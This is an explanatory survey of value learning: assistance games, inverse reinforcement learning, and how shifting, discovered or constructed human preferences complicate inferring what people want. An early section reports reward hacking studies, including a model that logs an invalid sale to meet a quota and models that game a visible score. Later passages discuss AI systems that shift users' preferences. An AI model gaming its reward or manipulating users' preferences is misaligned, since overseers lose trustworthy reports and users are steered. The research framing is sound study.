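# Changing human preferences and teachers who are still learning their own values in value learning

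## Value learning and the assumption of a known, fixed goal

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people want and act on that, instead of on a goal written in advance. It is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. Researchers distinguish a person's *preferences*, the ranking of options that shows in their choices or statements, from their *values*, the things they think matter and would give as reasons for their preferences. Most formal models represent both with a single parameter, θ (theta), and assume that the person already knows θ and that it never changes. But people find out what they like by trying things. Their tastes also change, sometimes because of the machines they use, and they live among others who have views about what is acceptable.

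### Why not write the goal down?

The usual way to give a machine a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to whatever happens. In reinforcement learning, the machine then searches by trial and error for behaviour that earns a high total. But the number seldom captures everything its designer meant. Norbert Wiener warned of this in 1960, and *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites his warning along with the story of King Midas and a vacuum robot from a well-known textbook. If the robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, its best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

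Researchers call this reward hacking or specification gaming, and it persists in more capable models. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the scoring rule itself is wrong from cases where the rule is reasonable but the environment has a loophole, a distinction it describes as fuzzy. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) includes an example of a model that meets its sales quota by logging an invalid sale. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a set of small text puzzles with two scores, one that the model sees and a hidden one that measures what the designers actually wanted. Without any training on the task, frontier models did well on the visible score and badly on the hidden one. Further reinforcement learning, on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, did not fix this, because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before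 they encountered the safe one.

### Inferring the goal from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses the procedure by inferring the reward function that observed behaviour was serving. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour. The designers of a self-driving car, for instance, would use recordings of human drivers to work out how heavily to weigh speed against distance from the car in front, instead of guessing. Ng and Russell wanted the reward function, and not just a copy of the behaviour, because they considered it the "most succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of the task (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). A machine that has learned the driver's aim can still work out what to do on an unfamiliar road, where a copied habit may fail.

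But many reward functions make the same drive optimal (a function that gives zero reward to everything makes every drive optimal), so an IRL algorithm needs a further rule for choosing among them. A common rule starts from a probability distribution over reward functions and assumes that the person picks better actions more often than worse ones.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using IRL to align a machine with a person. One is that a machine that adopted the inferred reward function as its own would pursue the person's goals for itself. For example, IRL can infer that someone who goes to the kitchen for coffee every morning wants coffee, but the machine would then try to get coffee for itself. Making the human's reward the machine's objective easily fixes this, because the machine then uses what it learns about coffee to get it for the human.

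The other flaw is harder to fix. Standard IRL assumes that the person is an expert doing a task as if unobserved, so it doesn't account for teaching or for questions from the learner. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A decent teacher would explain the steps, show where the spare beans are, and let the learner make mistakes, and the learner would ask what an unfamiliar button does.

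### The cooperative game

Their replacement was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game for two players on the same side. Later work mostly calls it an assistance game. Its ingredients are these:

- S, the possible states of the world, which both players observe;
- A_H and A_M, the actions open to the human and to the machine;
- T(s′ | s, h, m), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the human does h and the machine does m;
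- Θ, the set of possible reward parameters, of which one, θ, is the true one;
- R(s, h, m; θ), the reward, which both players receive in full;
- P₀, a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A single draw from P₀ settles the starting state and θ before play begins. The human sees θ. The machine does not, and θ keeps its value until the game is over. At every step the two players look at the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did and collect the same reward. An optimal pair of policies maximises the expected value of

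Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, h_t, m_t; θ).

The human's policy can depend on both θ and the history so far, while the machine's policy can depend only on the history.

This definition includes no separate reward for the human to teach or the machine to ask questions, but both behaviors arise anyway. The human's current actions affect the machine's belief about θ, which affects what the machine does later, and the human shares the resulting reward. An action that reveals θ therefore has value beyond its immediate reward. Similarly, asking a question may use up a step, but the answer improves every step after it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an optimal pair of policies needs only the current state and the machine's belief about θ, not the rest of the history.

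In their smallest example, a human and a machine make office supplies. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. Then the machine makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. An expert human who ignores the machine makes two of whichever item is worth more, and makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

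Suppose a paperclip is worth θ = 0.49 and a staple is worth 1 − θ = 0.51. An expert makes two staples, so the machine infers that staples are worth more and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the machine makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on the first move but gains 4.1 on the second. In general, starting with one of each gives a total of 51, and starting with two staples gives 92(1 − θ), so one of each is better when θ is between 41/92 and, by symmetry, 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). In that range, the best teacher makes a choice that an expert would call a mistake.

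In a larger test of the idea, a simulated human steered a robot around a grid with several patches of reward while the robot ran a standard IRL algorithm. The robot then had to act alone from a random starting square. In one condition the human simply maximised reward by heading for the best patch and staying there. In the other, the human chose a route designed to inform the robot, which in the example the paper illustrates visited both high-reward areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, with either 3 or 10 features to learn, the deliberate teacher did better on every measure, including regret, the reward lost because the robot's estimate of θ was imperfect. The robot also learned best when it expected a somewhat noisy human, because a perfect human would take the same route under too many values of θ.

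The experiment had no human participants, so it shows what good teaching would achieve but not whether anyone teaches this way. Still, if users of such systems have a reason to teach, designers should expect them to break the expert assumption that ordinary IRL relies on.

### What the human's knowledge buys

The game is hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown how to turn it into a planning problem for a single agent, a coordinator who instructs both players. The coordinator doesn't know θ, so each instruction to the human has to cover every case, as in "if you want soup, add tomatoes; if you want a sandwich, wait". There are |A_H|^|Θ| such instructions. With three possible actions and six possible recipes, that is 729, and each additional recipe triples the number.

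Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got rid of this factor. While the algorithm plans, it already has the machine's intended reply to each human action. The human knows θ. So the algorithm can work out what the human would do for each θ and throw away every other instruction. Suppose the machine's plan is to do m now and to follow plan v(h) once it has seen the human do h. The value of that plan is then

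V(s, θ) = R(s, θ) + γ · max_h Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, h, m) · V_v(h)(s′, θ).

With three recipes, the older method took 395 seconds and the new one took about 0.11 seconds, making it about 3,500 times faster. With four or more recipes, the older method ran out of memory, while the new one still finished in under half a second.

It also let Malik and colleagues study optimal play in a kitchen game. A sandwich takes two portions of bread and one of meat, while soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The machine begins by adding meat. An expert who wants soup might add any of the ingredients next, but the machine would learn very little from bread. A human who is teaching adds tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but it is unmistakable to a machine that expects tomatoes from anyone who wants soup. The optimal CIRL pair made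 the right dish every time, whereas the IRL pair failed in up to half of the games. A very preliminary pilot gave some encouraging signs that real people teach this way too.

The equation contains the two assumptions that matter most for what follows. First, the maximum over h makes sense only for a human who can consult θ before acting, a "full information agent" in the paper's terms. Second, θ is the same on both sides of the equation, so the person's preferences don't change when the world moves to s′.

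Malik and colleagues relaxed the requirement that the human be perfectly rational. Their method also handles a human who is merely more likely to choose better actions, as long as the probabilities depend on how good each action really is under θ. This covers a cook who sometimes reaches for the wrong ingredient. The model can't accommodate a cook who doesn't yet know whether they like soup, because that cook acts on a belief about θ that changes with every spoonful, and the planner would have to track that belief as well.

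### Assistance games in 2026

Since then, research has mostly focused on scale and speed. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in the video game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10^400 possible houses was the goal. Earlier studies had handled fewer than twenty possible goals. A neural network predicts the goal and the human's next moves, and a search procedure uses those predictions to plan. Participants rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. To build their model of human behaviour, the researchers recorded players with the target house laid over the game as a transparent blueprint, so each player could see the goal, θ, on the screen.

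*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to language-model assistants. It writes θ as a description in ordinary language and has the assistant ask a question only when the expected improvement in its help outweighs the bother to the user. On a household planning benchmark, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, while one trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The users were simulated, with preferences drawn once at the start of each conversation and then held fixed.

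*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human cannot correct a robot's wrong guess about the goal. The two are finishing a small block structure together, with one block each still to place. The squat design needs both blocks at the side, and the tall design needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the human wants the squat design and puts a block at the side. An ordinary IRL robot treats this as weak evidence, since someone building the tall design would do the same half the time. If b was the robot's initial probability for the squat design, Bayes' rule raises it only to 2b/(1 + b). That is below one half whenever b is below one third, and the robot then puts its block on top. If the human had started on top, the robot would have put its block at the side. So when b is below one third, the tall structure gets built whatever the human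 does.

The players can avoid this problem if each reasons one step further about the other. A human who wants the tall design and knows that the robot might misread a side block will put the block on top, where the robot is unlikely to misread it. A robot that expects this becomes certain, on seeing a side block, that the human wants the squat design, however unlikely it thought that design before. Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives optimal play in any game where each goal has its own signalling move and the human can signal without lowering the reward. The computation grows only in proportion to the numbers of goals and actions. They call the resulting robot corrigible, meaning that the human can always steer it to their intended goal. The proof holds in the limit of perfect rationality, and many real tasks will lack such a signal for every goal. It also assumes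 that the human already has a goal in mind.

### Three assumptions

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the first author of the 2016 paper, has never presented its model of the human as accurate. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Hadfield-Menell called a static set of preferences part of the "simplest possible set of assumptions", chosen because it allowed technical progress on a related problem. On this account, θ is closer to what moral philosophers call welfare, or to "what you would like the system to do", than to preferences in the everyday sense. This makes a fixed θ more plausible, but it also makes it less likely that anyone can observe θ directly.

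CIRL assumes that the teacher knows θ. Hadfield-Menell was already considering a person who has fixed preferences but learns them only through experience, and described this as a richer class of problems than CIRL covers. The assistive bandit, which models helping someone who is still learning what they like, belongs to that class.

The assumption that θ never changes still allows for some changes in what a person wants. If someone wants coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, a fixed θ can represent this because the time of day is part of the world state. Hadfield-Menell considered it an open question whether every kind of change can be reduced to a fixed θ in this way, and also thought it philosophically unclear what a machine *ought* to do while someone's values shift.

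In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) have since let θ change from round to round. The human sees each new θ, and the whole sequence is set before play begins. They give efficient algorithms whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of policies would have received. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

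The guarantee fails once preferences can react to what the players do. In one simple game with three possible preferences and two signals, an adversary who picks each preference to do the most damage can make any learner lose at least a sixth of a point per round, out of a possible one, for as long as play continues. Real people don't choose their preferences to harm the learner, so an assistant may still do well when its users' preferences respond to it, but without this guarantee. Assistants that affect their users' tastes are common enough to have their own formal model, the Dynamic Reward MDP.

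**The game models one person, with no community around them.** The 2016 paper mentions a group of humans with competing objectives only as a possible extension. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell said that people call some things right and others wrong as the outcome of an evolving collective process, and asked how machines could become part of that process "without either subsuming or destroying it in bad ways". That question cannot be formulated in a game with a single human and a single θ.

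## Discovery, change, noise and construction: why a person's choices shift

Suppose someone orders tea every day for a week and coffee every day for the next. There are at least four possible explanations for the switch, and mistakes are only one of them. But a machine that assumes a single fixed θ has to fit one set of tastes to all fourteen orders, and it treats any order that doesn't fit as a mistake.

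### Four explanations

Write h_t for what the person orders on day t, and R(h; θ) for how much they value drink h.

- In *discovery*, θ is fixed but the person doesn't know it. They act on a belief b_t, a probability distribution over what their tastes might be, and order the drink with the highest expected value, h_t = argmax_h E[R(h; θ)] under b_t. Each cup updates b_t to b_t+1. Perhaps they had never tried decent coffee before day eight.
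- In *change*, θ_t itself becomes θ_t+1. The Dynamic Reward MDP, which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduced, describes this with a probability T(s_t+1, θ_t+1 | s_t, θ_t, m_t), so the machine's action m_t can affect the person's next preferences as well as the next state of the world.
- In *noise*, θ is fixed and the response is unreliable. The errors may be random, with P(h_t | θ) proportional to exp(β · R(h_t; θ)), where a higher β means fewer slips. Or they may be systematic, as when someone always taps the first drink on the menu.
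- In *construction*, there is no θ until someone asks. The person assembles a ranking in response to the question q_t, so θ_t = g(q_t), and a differently worded question might have produced a different ranking.

These causes can occur together. Becoming a parent, for example, may both teach someone what parenthood is like and change what they care about. Philosophers call this a transformative experience.

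The cause of a shift can also lie inside or outside the person. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that preferences shift with age, hunger and the person's own past actions, and with tools, social networks and recommendation systems. Knowing where the cause lies doesn't tell us which of the four explanations is right. For example, an advertisement for coffee is outside the person, but it could inform them, change their taste, trick them into a purchase, or suggest a preference where they had none.

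### What to serve next

| Explanation | What to expect | What an assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | More coffee, unless something untried turns out better. The person thinks coffee would have been better last week too. | Order coffee, give the tea week little weight, and offer tastes of other drinks. |
| Change | Coffee for now, though tastes may move again. The person thinks tea was right last week. | Give recent orders more weight, keep checking, and find out what caused the switch. |
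| Noise | A mixture, if the errors are random. If they are systematic, coffee only for as long as their cause lasts. | Average over random errors. Remove the cause of systematic ones, for instance by reordering the menu. |
| Construction | An order that depends on the question. "Coffee?" may get coffee, and "Something to help you relax?" may get tea. | Ask in several ways and rely on answers that agree. Where they don't, help the person think the options over. |

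The pattern of orders is evidence against purely random noise. Someone who tossed a coin every morning would order one drink for a week and then the other for a week in only one of every 8,192 fortnights, on average. But a systematic error can easily produce this pattern. If the ordering app moved coffee to the top of its menu on day eight, a person who always taps the first item would switch to coffee that day and keep ordering it.

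All four explanations can therefore predict coffee on day fifteen, but an assistant that picks the wrong one can end up serving the wrong drink. An assistant that mistakes discovery for random noise will give the seven choices of each drink equal weight and go on serving tea to someone who has learned that they prefer coffee. One that mistakes the menu's effect for a change of taste will keep ordering coffee for a tea drinker.

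### Why behaviour cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that more data would not be enough. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, meaning what the person does in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, ignorance and bias. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R).

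Their first theorem states that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The one-line proof chooses the planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs π. The theorem holds even if the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the person for longer would not narrow down the reward function.

Three extreme pairs of preferences and ways of choosing fit the fourteen orders perfectly. The person may want nothing and follow a rule of ordering tea one week and coffee the next. They may be perfectly rational and want what they ordered each day. Or they may hate what they ordered each day and always pick the option they like least.

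The four explanations are also pairs of this kind if the state includes the date and the history so far. Discovery combines a fixed taste for coffee with a planner that starts out ignorant. Change combines a rational planner with a reward that depends on the date. A systematic error combines a taste for tea with a planner that taps the top item on the menu. Construction comes close to the first extreme pair, because the planner has no reward function to use until someone asks.

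This ignorance can lead to large losses. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. Suppose the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. A machine that always serves tea loses 2 a day, compared with serving coffee, if the person prefers coffee. If it alternates, it loses an average of 1 a day whichever drink they prefer, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

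Favouring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three extreme pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Running p on R produces π, so no pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than π itself. The three extreme pairs need only π and a few more lines of code, so they are among the simplest.

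The sign of the reward function is also ambiguous. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If p and R produce the observed behaviour π, then so do −p and −R, because (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The program for the second pair is barely longer, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants coffee from one who wants to avoid it and always fails.

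Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the extreme ones. They reason that an accurate account of human bias needs a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true pair has the shortest program. But the sign reversal doesn't depend on the conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't identify the true pair.

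### Assumptions that help

People constantly judge what others want and when they slip up, and these judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*.

The usual assumption is that people pick better options more often than worse ones. This rules out the person who always picks the worst drink, but it makes a repeated mistake look like a preference. A machine that relies on it may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose, an example Carroll and colleagues mention. Some researchers instead model a particular bias, such as the pull of immediate rewards, and estimate its strength together with the preferences. Others learn how people err in tasks where the goal is known and apply the result to tasks where it isn't, which works only if people make similar errors in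 both.

An assistant could shuffle the tea drinker's menu, arrange a blind tasting or ask about last week. If the orders return to tea once coffee is no longer at the top, the menu order probably caused the switch. If the person says that coffee would have been better all along, that supports discovery. But what people say is also behaviour, and they can misremember or rationalise. To use their answers, the assistant must assume that they mostly report sincerely and know what they are reporting.

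### Preferences that form when someone asks

All of this evidence is easier to interpret if the person had a ranking before being asked, and psychologists have found cases where that is doubtful. Suppose one bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while another offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the safe bet is worth $3.95 and the long shot $3.94. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 male students to choose between the bets in pairs like this one. About an hour later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

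Utility theory predicts that people will put the higher price on the bet they chose, but 127 of the students (73%) put the higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Students rarely chose the long shot and put the higher price on the safe bet, and 83% never did.

In a smaller experiment, 14 men played for real money, gave each answer three times and heard their earlier answers before giving the last one. Six always reversed in the predicted direction and five sometimes did. One participant, whose interview Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and then 550. Someone who acts on such answers is open to a "money pump". They buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet they prefer, and sell that for 400, so they have lost 150 points and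 hold neither bet. Of the 11 participants interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether these reversals could be random slips around a stable preference. They assumed that a participant truly prefers the safe bet with probability p in both tasks, and misreports that preference at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. When they solved for p, the results of the three experiments required p(1 − p) to be between 0.27 and 0.32, which is impossible because p(1 − p) is at most 0.25 for any probability p.

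The reversals were also replicated. In 1973, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the study in a Las Vegas casino, reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. For one typical pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) recounts how two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, then set out to discredit the finding. They tested thirteen possible objections, including that the experimenters had been psychologists, and still found the reversals.

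This evidence rules out purely random noise around a single ranking, but not systematic bias. Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it down too little. In a later experiment, nearly two-thirds of reversals were attributed to long shots that people priced above what they would accept in a direct choice. But as Slovic points out, "overpricing" describes only a gap between the two answers, so it gives no reason to conclude that choices reveal θ and prices distort it.

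Slovic reviews another study that makes this harder to dismiss. When participants chose between two road-safety programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other participants filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their answers implied a preference for that programme. It is not obvious which group was mistaken.

The best evidence against construction comes from experimental markets, where economists finally eliminated preference reversals through repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But this result fits both discovery and construction. Participants may have been finding out what they had wanted all along, or they may have learned from the penalties to settle on a ranking and stick to it.

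Slovic applies the constructed view to decisions that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as those about jobs, surgery or environmental policy. Deciding who should receive a donated kidney may be another such case, since people give different answers on different days. A regular tea drinker who orders tea again is probably not constructing a preference. In unfamiliar cases, Slovic endorses the view that survey designers act more like architects than archaeologists. The same applies to an assistant that asks people about such cases, so it needs to choose its questions carefully because they partly determine the answers.

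### Does choosing change what people like?

If answers help to form preferences, choosing might too. Since 1956, psychologists have tested this by asking people to rate some objects, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen object's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall, an effect called spreading. The standard explanation is that people adjust their preferences to feel better about their choice.

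Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued that this design would show spreading even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice adds information about what the person liked from the start. Someone who rates two prints almost equally and then picks one probably preferred it all along, so the second rating is likely to favour it more clearly than the first.

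Their simplest illustration uses an experiment with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys, which involved three equally rated items, A, B and C. Children who had chosen A over B then chose B over C only 37% of the time, compared with 53% for children who had received A without choosing. The experimenters took 50% as the rate to expect from stable preferences. But only three of the six possible rankings put A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and only the first of these puts B above C. The expected rate with stable preferences is therefore about 33%, close to the 37% observed.

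Chen and Risen also asked 80 students to rank fifteen art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Some made the choice before the second ranking and others after it. Spreading also appeared in the group that chose after the second ranking, where the choice could not have caused it.

This criticism weakened the old evidence but did not disprove the effect. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) found an error in Chen and Risen's theorem, though a version of it holds in a particular case. They also pointed to spreading in experiments on "blind" choices, which reveal nothing about what the participants like. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled studies whose designs avoid the problem and concluded that choosing does change preferences.

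By contrast, *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a large online experiment with monetary lotteries. Participants first compared a lottery with an alternative that was randomly set to be clearly better or clearly worse, so almost any sensible person would choose as the experimenters intended. They then compared the same lottery with a new lottery. Those who had chosen the original lottery in the first comparison picked it in the second about as often as those who had rejected it.

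These results are compatible. The first choice between lotteries involved no trade-off and so gave people little to justify, and Kanwal and Tran report that choices change preferences mostly when those preferences are already weak or uncertain. The statistical point matters for assistants in any case, because an assistant that logs a rating, a choice and a second rating will tend to see the person's ratings move towards what they chose, even if θ never changed.

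### Putting θ into the state

Formally, a fixed reward function can represent changing preferences. A fixed θ can already describe someone who prefers coffee in the morning and tea in the afternoon, because the state includes the time of day. We can add the person's current preferences to the state in the same way, so that it becomes (s_t, θ_t) and the reward depends on both parts.

Changing preferences can always be described using a fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that for any rule U that scores a whole history, including the person's preferences along the way, there is an ordinary decision problem with a fixed reward function and the same optimal policies. Their construction stores the entire history in the state and gives no reward until the end, when the reward is U's score for that history. The construction doesn't determine which U to use, so someone has to choose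 it first.

Suppose the tea drinker's taste really does change after day seven, and the assistant serves coffee on day ten. One rule scores each cup by the person's preferences on the day they drink it, so the coffee is a success. Another scores every cup by their day-one preferences, so the coffee is a failure. Each rule gives a fixed reward function once the state includes the history, but the history doesn't determine which rule to use.

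The morning coffee poses no difficulty because the person has the same view, at both times of day, of what to serve when. The difficulty arises when a person's earlier and later preferences about the same event conflict. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have.

They illustrate it with two stories. Diana is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer's nudges to exercise, but once energised she wants them, even for the times when she is tired. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want to see them if he came to believe them. In both stories, the person at first values the AI's influence at −100 and being left alone at 10, and afterwards values influence at 100 and being left alone at −100. Many people would side with the energised Diana and with the Bob who has not yet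 seen any conspiracy theories, but a rule that uses only these numbers has to treat the two cases alike. A modeller could add the missing information, such as whether the influence relied on deception, but someone would then have to decide how much deception matters. The enlarged state was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary.

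## Learning from and helping a person who is still finding out what they like

If the person switched from tea to coffee because they discovered that they like coffee, their early orders show what they believed about their tastes, not what those tastes were. A machine can watch and try to infer θ from how the person's choices develop, or it can also influence what they get to try.

### What a change of mind reveals

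*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that a learner's behaviour is sometimes better evidence of what they want than an expert's, even though learners make more mistakes. In the paper's smallest example, a person chooses between two buttons. Button A normally delivers an apple and button B a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. An observer sees each press and each fruit, and tries to work out which fruit the person prefers.

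Suppose ε is 0.5, so that both buttons do the same thing. An expert knows this and presses at random, so the observer learns nothing from their presses. A learner doesn't know it, and their first press is uninformative because they have no opinion of either button yet. But if they press A, get a banana and press A again, they probably like bananas, and if they switch to B, they probably wanted an apple. This second press is equally informative for every ε, because the learner is reacting to the fruit they got and not to the odds. When ε is small, the observer learns more from the expert, because each press shows fairly directly which fruit the expert wants.

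Giles and Chan also found mixed results in larger simulations. In a grid world with 25 possible reward functions, learners were more informative than experts when both acted quite randomly (β = 2), but less informative when both acted more reliably (β = 10). In small random environments, a single attempt by a learner revealed less than one by an expert, but a long series of attempts revealed more. An expert keeps demonstrating the same good route, while a learner reacts to many routes, including bad ones.

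But the observer has to know that it is watching a learner. In the grid world, it initially gave each reward function a probability of 4%. When it assumed the learner was an expert, its probability for the true reward function was still barely above 4% after 181 attempts. It did worst on the earliest attempts, which supports letting participants practise before recording them, as researchers commonly do. Smaller errors about *how* the person learns mattered less. Giles and Chan varied a setting, λ, that controls how much learners rely on the rewards that followed an action rather than on their existing estimates. When the true λ was 0.5, an observer that assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%.

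*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) showed how an observer can infer a reward function from a single improvement in a learner's behavior. In the paper's example, Bob, who speaks only French, watches Alice learn a Japanese board game from her grandfather. Bob can't follow the explanations, but he can see how Alice's play changes, and he assumes it is improving.

More precisely, the observer assumes that a learner with policy π₁ moves to a new policy π₂ that picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect from doing a and then continuing with π₁, including a small bonus for acting unpredictably, and α controls how random the new policy is. Taking logarithms gives

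α · ln π₂(a | s) = Q(s, a) − (a term that depends only on s).

The new policy therefore reveals Q, apart from a constant in each state. Q includes future rewards as well as the immediate one, so the observer has to remove the future part. It can do this if it knows both policies and how the world responds to actions:

r̂(s, a) = α · ln π₂(a | s) + αγ · E_s′[KL(π₁(· | s′) ‖ π₂(· | s′))].

The KL term measures how much the two policies differ in the next state, s′. Jacq and colleagues prove that r̂ has the same optimal policy as the true reward function, although the two functions may assign different reward values.

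This lets the observer outperform the learner. In one grid world, the learner scored −19.7 at first and 0.72 after one improvement. A machine that recovered r̂ from those two policies and then optimised it scored 5.68, the best possible score. Observers normally see actions rather than whole policies, so Jacq and colleagues also estimated the policies from 1,000 sampled moves after each update. The machine then outscored three of four kinds of learner, including one whose improvements were random steps towards the optimal policy. It scored slightly below the fourth (3.65 against 3.99), but the gap was smaller than the variation between runs.

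Jacq and colleagues then tested the observer on simulated robots, scoring it on a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed performance and 1 is its last. The observer scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three robots but −0.99 on the Hopper, a one-legged robot that often fell over early in training. They suspect that the observer wrongly inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding. An assistant could make the same error with a beginner who keeps ending up in situations they don't want.

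Other work makes different assumptions about how learners improve. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) extends the approach to other update rules. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) needs only the learner's states and actions. However, it assumes that the observer knows the learning rate, which is reasonable for software but much less so for a person.

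### How much an observer can recover

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied an observer who knows only that the person is learning successfully. They modelled the person as a *no-regret* learner, whose average regret per round falls to zero over time, and proved that this assumption is too weak to recover the full reward function. For example, someone who orders coffee every day from the start has no regret if coffee is worth 1 and every other drink 0, but they also have none if all the drinks are equally good. Their orders are the same in both cases, so the observer cannot tell which is true, however long they watch.

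The observer can still identify a good choice. If it always predicts that the person's latest order is their favourite, and drinks are worth between 0 and 1, its total loss exceeds the person's by at most 1. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) gives a similar result for options whose payoffs change, using an algorithm that never observes a payoff but has regret close to that of the person it watches. This is enough for an assistant that only has to keep serving the favourite, but if the favourite runs out, the assistant can't tell which drink the person likes second best.

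To learn how much better one drink is than another, the observer needs the person to sometimes order worse drinks, and to order them less often the worse they are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues model this with a learner who gradually comes to choose each action a with probability proportional to exp(β · R(a)). The observer can then work out differences in value from the logarithms of how often the person has chosen each option. If β is 1 and someone's orders are 60% coffee, 30% tea and 10% juice, coffee is worth ln(60/30) ≈ 0.69 more than tea, and tea is worth ln(30/10) ≈ 1.10 more than juice.

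The early orders, which reflect mistaken beliefs, stay in the average but count for less and less. If the learner's total error grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, then so does the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the observer's average error shrinks towards zero. The guarantee is weaker when the person rarely orders some of the drinks. It also assumes an odd sort of person, who eventually knows the value of every drink perfectly but keeps ordering bad ones. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't capture the limits of human rationality.

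A more natural source of information is the way people explore. Someone who gives up on juice after two glasses probably finds it much worse than coffee, while someone who keeps returning to tea for a month probably finds the two close. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) showed that an observer who knows the person's learning algorithm can use this pattern to estimate how much each drink is worth, not just how the drinks rank. But some people might order at random for a fixed trial period and then commit to the winner. Their exploration doesn't depend on what they enjoyed, so the observer can't tell from it how much worse the other drinks were.

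Guo and colleagues also proved that if the person orders a bad drink n times on average, no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(16√n) when estimating that drink's value. Efficient learners therefore reveal little about the drinks they reject, because they order bad drinks only about log T times in T rounds. Halving the limit requires quadrupling n, which for such a learner means going from 100 rounds to 100 million.

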